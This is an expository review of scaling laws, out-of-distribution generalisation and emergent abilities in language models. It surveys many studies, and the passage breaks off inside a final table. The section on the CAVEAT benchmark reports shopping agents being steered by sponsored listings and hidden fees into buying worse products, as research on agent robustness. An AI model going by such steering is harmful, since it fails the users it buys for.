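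Suppose a larger training run halves the excess loss on familiar text. If k is 1, the excess loss on unfamiliar text also halves. If k is 2, it falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and if k is 0.5, it falls only to 71 percent. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, call these cases linear transfer, accelerating returns and diminishing returns. The names describe proportional changes. In absolute terms, when k is 0.5, each further drop of 0.01 in familiar loss brings a larger drop in unfamiliar loss than the one before.

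Kaplan and colleagues found that losses on web pages and on books differed by a roughly constant amount, which is the special case where K and k are both 1.

The law implies that if two training methods follow the same curve and have equal loss on familiar text, they also have equal loss on unfamiliar text. So if one method matches the other's loss on familiar text with a third of the data, it does the same on unfamiliar text, whatever the values of K and k. The gain differs between the two kinds of text only if the method moves the model onto a different curve.

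*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports that its predictions extrapolate well to 20 times the compute used for fitting, and suggests that failures beyond that range come from errors in estimating the lowest losses that scaling can reach.

### Training text determines the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that move a language model onto a different curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and varied one factor at a time. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokeniser or architecture had little effect, and changing the model's size, context length or learning rate had almost none.

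The table gives some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a Transformer, while Mamba, like an LSTM, carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader collection of cleaned web pages. The last three columns give the loss on the correct answers in MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) and PIQA (questions about everyday physics).

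| Model | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

Models trained on The Pile and models trained on C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but the Pile models do better on exam questions and the C4 models do better on the other two tests. Switching between the two architectures makes much less difference. In the work on CLIP, too, robustness came mostly from the training images and little from the training method.

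However, the experiment covered only ordinary settings. The strongest weight decay was 0.1, whereas Kim and colleagues needed 3.2 for their larger networks, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test Muon or ensembles. They also note that the rule may not hold when a network is made deeper during training, which changed how loss translated into accuracy in earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues.

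The training objective can matter a great deal outside language. Li and colleagues trained over 120 networks on electrocardiograms, some to predict diagnoses and others to learn from the signals alone. On unfamiliar clinical tasks, the second group had up to 7.6 times the transfer efficiency (measured by the exponent k) of the first. All the language models in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study learned by predicting the next token, so their result does not rule out a similar effect in text.

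### Equal loss and equal ability

Lourie and colleagues rely on this study as their evidence for treating models with equal loss and the same pretraining data as equally capable. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a narrower measure, the loss on correct answers, and leave open whether the models also behave alike. The loss on a correct answer can fall smoothly while the model still chooses a wrong one. For example, their Mamba model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, although its loss on them followed the curve.

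Even test losses match only approximately between models with equal training loss. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on it, but their average losses over five tests are 3.88 and 4.04. The gap is about the same between slightly smaller models. The smaller models' loss is 0.08 higher on FineWeb-Edu and about 0.3 higher on the tests, so the gap between architectures corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.04 in training loss. This is about as large as Muon's advantage over AdamW in one of the comparisons above. Some of the gap may be noise, because the models trained on The Pile and C4 show no consistent gap. Still, equal training loss is a safer guide to test loss when a new method has a large advantage than when it has a small one.

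The relationship between in-distribution loss and benchmark scores does not hold when the training data change. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained three models with different architectures and text mixtures, and found that in-distribution loss did not track the models' benchmark scores. When they switched the training text partway through a run, the relationship changed abruptly.

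One proposed way to predict a model's benchmark scores is to measure its loss on text written for that purpose. A language model extracts the concepts behind benchmark questions and expands related web pages into new passages about those concepts. Loss on these passages predicted scores across many published models, with a typical error of about 4 points out of 100. Because the passages are based on the same benchmarks whose scores they predict, this result is weaker evidence about abilities that no benchmark covers.

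BETR, the data-selection filter that favours text resembling chosen benchmarks, produced a large gain on those benchmarks but almost none on 39 others. Researchers therefore need to measure performance on each kind of task separately after changing the training data.

### Which gaps close with scale

A falling average loss can hide slow improvement on some kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks how the performance gap between test sets changes as models grow, using 255 models trained at matched compute budgets.

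Suppose that at some compute budget the excess loss on one group of texts is twice that on another, and that both losses fall as power laws in compute, one with an exponent of 0.08 and the other with 0.05. If the group with the higher loss has the larger exponent, a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.6. If it has the smaller exponent, the ratio rises to about 2.5, even though both losses fall.

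Held and colleagues found that performance across the academic subjects in MMLU became more equal with scale. For regional varieties of English, gaps narrowed or widened depending on how many people speak the variety. More compute can therefore improve a model on every kind of text and still widen the gap for some readers. Finding out whether a gain holds for an uncommon dialect requires measuring it on that dialect at more than one scale.

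### Forcing a model off its preferred wording

Loss measures how well a model predicts text written by others. When a model solves a problem, it also has to continue from what it has already written, and an unusual sentence early in the solution can lead to text unlike its training data.

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, test this by blocking the model's most probable next token whenever it would start a new word, which forces the model to use its second choice. A stronger version blocks the eight most probable tokens. The prompt stays the same, so a failure cannot come from misunderstanding an instruction to avoid certain words.

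They measure the size of each disturbance in bits. If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.8 and "music" a probability of 0.1, forcing it to write "music" is a disturbance of log2(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits.

The main measure is retention, the share of problems a model solves without blocking that it still solves with blocking. The table shows retention on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 when only the top token is blocked. Base models have only been pretrained, while aligned models have also been trained to follow instructions.

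| Parameters | Base model (percent) | Aligned model (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6 | 6 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 48 |
| 32 billion | 59 | 93 |
| 72 billion | 39 | 85 |

Retention rises steeply with model size, but the largest base model does worse than the one with 32 billion parameters. This drop of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is a little under three standard errors with at most 100 questions for each model. The smaller drop between the two largest aligned models could easily be due to chance.

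Alignment training helped more as models grew. With eight tokens blocked, the aligned 32-billion-parameter model retained 74 percent and its base version 13 percent. The disturbance was also larger for the aligned models in this family, because they assign more probability to their first choice. In Meta's Llama 3 family, alignment made almost no difference at 8 billion parameters but a large one at 70 billion, so testing only the smaller model would have missed the benefit.

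The effect depends on the task. Base and aligned models differed little on factual questions. Nearly every model scored zero on Python programming, because Python has no synonyms for keywords such as "return". This limits what the test can show about code.

Retention also differs from effective robustness. Kamijo and colleagues did not fit a line predicting retention from ordinary accuracy, so the larger models may simply be better at mathematics and have more room for error. A second-choice word may also be common in the training text, so the experiment measures recovery from an unplanned word more directly than it measures generalisation to new data.

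### Wrong steps and new numbers

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted a mistake in the opening steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked 13 models to finish it. In one problem, a player joins nine groups of four other people, and the altered solution says that 9 × 4 = 15.

The experiments covered five kinds of change, with 100 problems for each. Arithmetic errors did the most harm, reducing small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 percent, but they affected larger models much less. Missing steps, and false statements attributed to the problem's author, reduced small models' accuracy by about 10 percent. Irrelevant extra steps reduced accuracy by at most 6 percent. A change of units, which leaves the mathematics valid, still reduced mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5 percent.

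Scale therefore protects against some disturbances more than others. But the 13 models came from seven companies and differed in age and training as well as size, and the companies do not publish the sizes of several models. So the trend is weaker evidence about the effect of size than Kamijo and colleagues' comparison within one model family.

Changing the numbers in a problem is a milder test, because the correct method stays the same. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, built a program that replaces the numbers with other small numbers and recalculates the answer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of three models with 31 billion to 120 billion parameters fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, most scores stayed near or above 98 percent.

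The models may remember parts of GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, but the drop in accuracy could have other causes. Barker and colleagues started from problems that a model had already solved. The model probably solved some of them by luck, so accuracy would drop somewhat even on a fresh set of equally familiar problems. Automatic rewriting is also more likely to introduce a mistake into a long problem than a short one, although they checked the results in several stages. Rerunning the original problems as a control would show how much of the drop comes from the new numbers.

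### Little-used programming languages

Changing the programming language can produce a larger shift while keeping the underlying task the same. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked models to solve them in five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in each of these languages. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests.

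The five models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best of them solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The table gives the highest score in each unusual language across all models and prompting methods.

| Language | How programs work | Public projects on GitHub | Best score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands move along a tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2 |
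| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Instructions lie on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Programs combine a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | Programs read like the script of a play | 11 | 2.5 |

Python has about 685,000 such projects. The score of 11.2 percent came from GPT-5.4, which solved 9 of the 20 easiest problems after running its programs and correcting them up to five times. No model solved any problem from the three harder levels in any of the five languages. These scores date from early 2026 and are weak evidence about the leading models at the end of the year.

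The prompt contained the language's full documentation, so the models could have learned it in context. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points. But Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. Examples seem to help most when they connect the new language to a familiar one.

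Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to a lack of training data. In the three languages they group as rarest, 70 to 100 percent of GPT-5.4's first attempts were not valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most first attempts were valid, but many carried out the wrong procedure.

Scarcity alone cannot explain the scores. Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck but a higher score, and Shakespeare has the fewest of all but scores higher than Whitespace. The languages are also difficult by design. Even someone who has mastered Brainfuck needs much longer to sort a list in it than in Python. The problems are the same in Python, but the language is both more familiar and easier to use, so the 89-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of unfamiliarity. A fairer comparison would use an invented language as convenient as Python, or measure how much the score rises after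 training on a few thousand Brainfuck programs.

### Reasoning step by step beyond the training data

Models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this method lets models solve problems outside their training distribution. Zhao and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that it does not. They trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles and found that written reasoning broke down when the task, length or format of the problem differed from training.

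Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, to apply operations such as "reverse" and "rotate" to short strings of symbols. Training covered short chains, and the test included chains of up to nine operations.

| Training examples | Written steps? | 3 operations (percent) | 5 operations (percent) | 9 operations (percent) |
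|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 22.3 |
| Three operations | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 79.3 |
| Three operations | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 5.1 |
| Three and five operations | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 90.4 |

A model trained on three-step chains solved 79 percent of nine-step chains when it wrote out its steps, and 5 percent when it did not. Liang and colleagues also tested new combinations by leaving one operation out of all the multi-step training examples and teaching that operation only in isolation. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67 and 87 percent.

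Their explanation is that each step is familiar even though the whole problem is not. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, so if each of nine steps has a 1 percent chance of error, the answer is wrong at most 9 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that the expected loss on the whole task is at most the sum of the expected losses on its steps, multiplied by a constant that does not depend on the number of steps.

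The argument depends on each step looking like the steps in training, and the table suggests that this is only partly true. The model that got 99.3 percent of three-step chains right would have got 98 percent of nine-step chains right if its steps had stayed equally reliable, but it got 79 percent. For the model trained on single operations, the same calculation predicts 77 percent, but the model got 22 percent. Steps become less reliable in longer chains, probably because the surrounding text looks less like the training examples.

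Accuracy also depends on what the model writes down. When Liang and colleagues removed the running record of the input and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 percent.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liang and colleagues kept the individual steps familiar and changed only their number and combination, whereas some of Zhao and colleagues' tests also changed the format or the operations themselves. Liang and colleagues' theory includes a further penalty for such changes. Pretraining may explain some of the remaining difference, since Qwen3-4B had presumably been trained on many worked solutions before it was given any puzzles, while Zhao and colleagues' models had no such prior training. If so, experiments on small models trained from scratch will underestimate how much written reasoning helps a pretrained model generalise.

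### Practising skills separately or together

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because developers can reward a model for individual skills or for whole tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on data structures, the lists and trees in which programs store information. One version of a model trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 into a list. Another trained on sequences of operations and was rewarded only if the final result was correct. Both trained for the same number of steps on inputs of length 5 to 10, and were tested on inputs of length up to 30.

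Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but often not on sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both. The pattern held for three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters and was stronger when the task alternated between inserting and deleting.

More practice is unlikely to fully explain the second version's advantage, even though a sequence contains more operations than a single exercise. In the hardest task used by He and colleagues, the model must build several partial results and then merge them. All versions were close to perfect on the individual operations, so there was little left to practise, yet the version trained on single operations soon dropped to almost zero as the problems grew.

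He et al. attribute the difference to errors that accumulate over a sequence and to intermediate states that never occur in the single exercises. This fits the results of Liang et al., whose model trained on single operations also became less reliable on longer chains. In both studies, some training on combining skills helped a great deal, even when the training sequences were much shorter than the test sequences.

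The training method also mattered. When He and colleagues trained a model to imitate correct worked solutions, it did well on problems of familiar length but much worse on longer ones. Performance fell less with reinforcement learning, but even the best model did worse as problems got longer. All these models are small, and it is unknown whether a model hundreds of times larger would still need combined practice.

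### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Kelly and colleagues at Google, consists of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

Repetition alone could produce a drop of that size, so the drop may not reflect a failure to generalise. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row 86 percent of the time. Showing that variation causes the drop would require comparing accuracy on the variants with accuracy on repeats of the original wording.

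The questions were also based on ones that some model had already answered wrongly. As with ImageNet-A, this selects for the weaknesses of existing models, and a later model may improve quickly for this reason alone. Errors in visual perception, rather than reasoning, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

The result still matters to anyone who wants to use a model unattended, because a 3 percent error rate, though small for a single question, adds up over a process with a hundred steps. But the result is evidence about reliability on simple tasks and does not show that the tasks lay outside the training distribution.

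### A proof that was in no training set

At the other extreme, AI has solved problems that no person had solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

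No training set contained this proof, so Claude cannot have recalled it. That refutes the strongest form of the claim that language models only reproduce what they have read. It is harder to say how far the proof is from the training data, because Claude had learned from a vast amount of mathematics and a new proof can consist largely of known techniques in a new arrangement. Such a proof would be out-of-distribution as a whole in Liang and colleagues' terms, even though most of its steps would not be. Still, finding the right arrangement among an enormous number of wrong ones is a much harder combination task than any in their experiments.

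The computer check also lets a model discard a faulty step and try again, so errors do not accumulate. Without the check, one error per million lines would leave about 17 mistakes in a text of this length, and any of them could invalidate the result. Success with the checker therefore shows that a system can reach a correct new result, but not how often it fails on the way. A model can prove a famous theorem in this setting and still make mistakes on easy questions where nothing checks its answers.

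According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so the proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. The proof is also not evidence about data efficiency, because nobody knows how much less training text would have been enough.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

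Unlike an open problem, the proposed test has an answer that researchers already know, so they can judge partial progress, repeat the test with different training methods, and see how the result changes with model size. A success would be strong evidence of generalisation, since the date limit excludes the theory and everything written about it from the training data.

The model would still have had earlier work to build on. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and mathematicians had developed most of the necessary geometry. The researchers could also accidentally give away the answer. A scanned book might contain a later editor's note, and asking the model for a new theory of gravity based on curved space would reveal the hardest idea.

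A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on. The model might fail because it had too little data to become competent at physics, rather than because it could not generalise beyond that data. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a second model, as a control, on an equally small sample of modern text that leaves out relativity, and compare the two models on ordinary physics problems. Failure would also be a poor basis for comparing the model with people, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed the test.

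## Emergent capabilities and why they might break a trend

Many of the small networks in the experiments above could not solve a school mathematics problem or write a working program. Current models can do both, and some of these abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. If a new ability changes how a model learns or handles unfamiliar inputs, a gain measured before that ability appeared may not last.

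*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion.

Researchers use "emergence" for several kinds of jump in measured performance. One kind appears when they compare fully trained models of different sizes. Another appears while a single network is training, between one checkpoint and the next. A jump can also come from the scoring alone, when a model improves steadily but gets credit only for complete success.

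The model size at which an ability appears can vary. In 2022, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions, but the 7-billion-parameter network described earlier, trained on DCLM-Baseline's filtered text, scored 52.8 percent. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, did better than chance and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

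### How a score can create a jump

If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9 |

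As p rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the rate of full success rises from about 3 percent to 60 percent. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task, although the number of wrong steps fell steadily.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported emergence arises in this way. When they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic, the share of fully correct answers jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. Small test sets made the jump look sharper, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test. With more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

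They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. More than 92 percent of the claims relied on two all-or-nothing scores, one for exactly matching the right answer and one for choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

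Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not help predict where accuracy would jump. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one score and rises steadily under another, though the jump matters either way to someone who needs all ten steps done correctly.

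A jump of this kind need not affect a data-efficiency gain. If a new method needs a third of the baseline's data to reach p = 0.9, it also needs a third of the data to reach 35 percent full success, because the score depends on p in the same way for both methods. A gain measured in points is less reliable because it depends on the starting value of p. Raising p by 0.05 adds 3 points to the score when p is 0.7, and 25 points when p is 0.9.

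### Jumps that remain under other scores

A smoother score does not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

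Some tasks also require a minimum model size, however performance is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer cannot solve unless it has enough layers.

### The same recipe with different results

Scaling studies usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot show how much an ability depends on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small Transformers of each size, differing only in random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly could not.

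As the networks grew, the share of runs scoring above 20 percent rose mostly gradually, but the most common score jumped. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably have seen a sudden new ability, when only the probability of success had changed. There was still a minimum size. One-layer networks never managed the longer numbers, even though they were perfect on familiar lengths, and successful runs became common only well above the minimum. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one based on loss.

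They found a similar split in the pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They randomly reinitialised its last attention layer and output layer, then continued training on news mixed with 10 percent exam questions, using 80 seeds. One group of runs scored near zero on MMLU because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25 percent or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around the guessing rate or above. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning the multiple-choice format than about knowledge.

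Another of their experiments tested unfamiliar inputs directly. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, such as "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move". Networks with three layers scored around 70 percent. Most networks with six layers scored 100 percent, and some scored 0. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

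This makes comparisons between single runs unreliable. Suppose a new method raises the chance of acquiring an ability from 40 to 60 percent, and a researcher trains one model with each method. In 16 percent of such comparisons, only the baseline succeeds, so the better method looks worse. In another 48 percent, both succeed or both fail. A trend can also reverse with scale because the chance of acquiring the ability changes. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes, but the average for successful runs did not.

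### What changes inside the network

A Transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced jumps in capability during training to changes in these heads. The study used Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

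In one task, the model must continue a sequence of numbers that has begun to repeat. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. At the same point, attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly developed clear patterns. One attended to the previous token, and another to the token the model had to copy. Larger models made this change earlier on average. All ten runs learned the task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did.

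To test whether the patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. But late in training the checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart, so the earlier one may already have learned everything else the task requires.

They also designed an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the network found the right inputs for another output bit. When they biased the attention towards the right inputs, the network learned almost immediately. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines tokens without attention, learned the right pattern far better than a Transformer. Architecture can affect whether and when an ability appears, although this comparison covers only one artificial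 task.

Such jumps may be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small Transformers with identical settings. The appearance of an attention head that attends to the previous token predicted when each network would learn to continue a repeated pattern, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15 percent of training. But in an artificial language where such a head was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire the ability. Adding a further condition removed the false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand.

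### How many tasks scale reliably?

The 39 percent figure cited earlier comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from one earlier study. Scores on 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend, so emergence is only one of several reasons a forecast can fail.

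The 39 percent applies to one set of models and tests, and the same task can behave differently elsewhere. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, where the number of answer options and other settings were different. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

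The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better when the models had equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they had equal loss on computer code. In their 2026 paper, they add that a well-chosen score makes task results more regular but does not remove all the irregularities.

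### Does a gain survive a new ability?

These findings support an argument against extrapolating gains from small models:

1. Researchers measured the gain in models that lacked a certain ability.
2. That ability changes how a model uses data or handles unfamiliar inputs.
3. A trend supports a forecast only while the conditions that produced it continue.
4. The earlier trend therefore gives no reason to expect the gain to last once the ability appears.

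Much of the evidence on data efficiency fits step 1. Kim and colleagues' models, for example, did little better than chance on Winogrande. But some comes from far more capable models, including networks with up to 72 billion parameters on which NVIDIA compared optimisers. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest a test that needs less compute. Some small networks have an ability that others of the same size lack, so researchers could compare a method's gain in the two groups.

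Some methods help only when a model is large enough. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers to mathematics problems only in models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but helped at 68 billion. A forecast based on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it wouldn't help the larger ones. But other researchers soon made instruction tuning work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so the threshold depended on how the model was built and trained as well as on its size.

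Greater scale can also make a proposed improvement unnecessary. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers blamed the architecture or the training objective and suggested using a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters.

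Smaller studies of this kind are hard to interpret. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) concludes that dividing a reasoning task among several agents helps only models that already reason fairly well. But the study used 15 problems per condition, and a model that solved none of them alone solved 27 percent when the task was divided, while the stronger Mixtral rose only from 40 to 53 percent.

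The main objection to step 3 is that pretraining loss stays smooth while individual abilities jump, so the conditions behind the trend may not have changed. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. Average loss then falls by 0.0002, a fortieth of the variation between seeds in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Many such small drops at different times would add up to a smooth curve.

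This is a good reply when the data-efficiency gain is measured in loss. It may also apply to abilities, since models with the same training data and equal loss tend to have similar abilities. A gain in loss should therefore carry over to abilities. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues report support this.

Models with equal loss do not necessarily have equal abilities. In Zhao and colleagues' 80 Qwen runs, pretraining loss formed a single smooth cluster, while MMLU results fell into separate groups. Loss is an even weaker guide to robustness, because two networks can fit the same training examples and then score 0 and 100 percent on unfamiliar ones. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a gain on unfamiliar inputs will last.

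Step 4 is too strong, because a new ability need not affect every method. For example, there is no obvious reason why learning to add longer numbers would change how much data an optimiser saves. The argument gives a specific reason for doubt only if someone can name the ability and explain how it would change the gain.

### Shopping agents that resist steering

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on buying products in simulated online marketplaces, where exactly one product was best for each request. One version of the marketplace steered agents towards other products with sponsored listings, delayed fees and six other common techniques. The other version offered the same products without the steering. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time without steering and 17.3 percent of the time with it.

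The table shows results with steering for several OpenAI models in the general retail marketplace. Reasoning effort sets how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Best product bought (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Low | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0 |

A forecast based on the models up to GPT-5 would have missed this improvement. But the scoring is all-or-nothing, which may exaggerate the jump. If a good purchase took ten independent correct decisions, scores of 11.7, 51.7 and 90 percent would mean getting each decision right 81, 94 and 99 percent of the time. GPT-5 could then have got each decision right about 70 percent of the time and still scored close to zero.

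The new robustness was also narrow. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 2,112 products per task instead of about 70. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort still bought the best product 90 percent of the time without steering, but with steering it failed in all 50 attempts and never looked past the first of 88 pages of results. These marketplaces may not be strictly out-of-distribution, since OpenAI does not publish its training data and real shops use similar techniques.

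Li and colleagues then tested an add-on that makes an agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gives it a tool for checking its choice before buying. In the general retail marketplace, the add-on raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0 to only 4.2 percent, but it raised the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, from 11.7 to 66.7 percent. Sol at high effort already scored 90 percent there, so it could gain at most 10 points. On the larger catalogue, however, the add-on raised Sol's score from 0 to 80 percent. The benefit depended on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and a test on Qwen alone would have made the add-on look almost useless.

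Very few studies measure the same gain before and after a new ability appears. Wei and colleagues' examples and the shopping add-on come closest, but they concern ways of adapting or using a pretrained model, and the shopping models differ in much more than one ability. None of the experiments above on weight decay, ensembles, optimisers or filters reports a data-efficiency gain separately for models with and without a particular ability. Researchers have tested pre-pretraining, a short stage of training on artificial data before the real text, on models with more than 3 billion parameters, but size alone does not show which abilities a model has gained.

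## Competing explanations of why gains last or fade

Whether a gain will last in models larger than any yet tested depends on what causes it. Five explanations cover most of the results so far.

| Explanation | Expected at larger scale | Experiment that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
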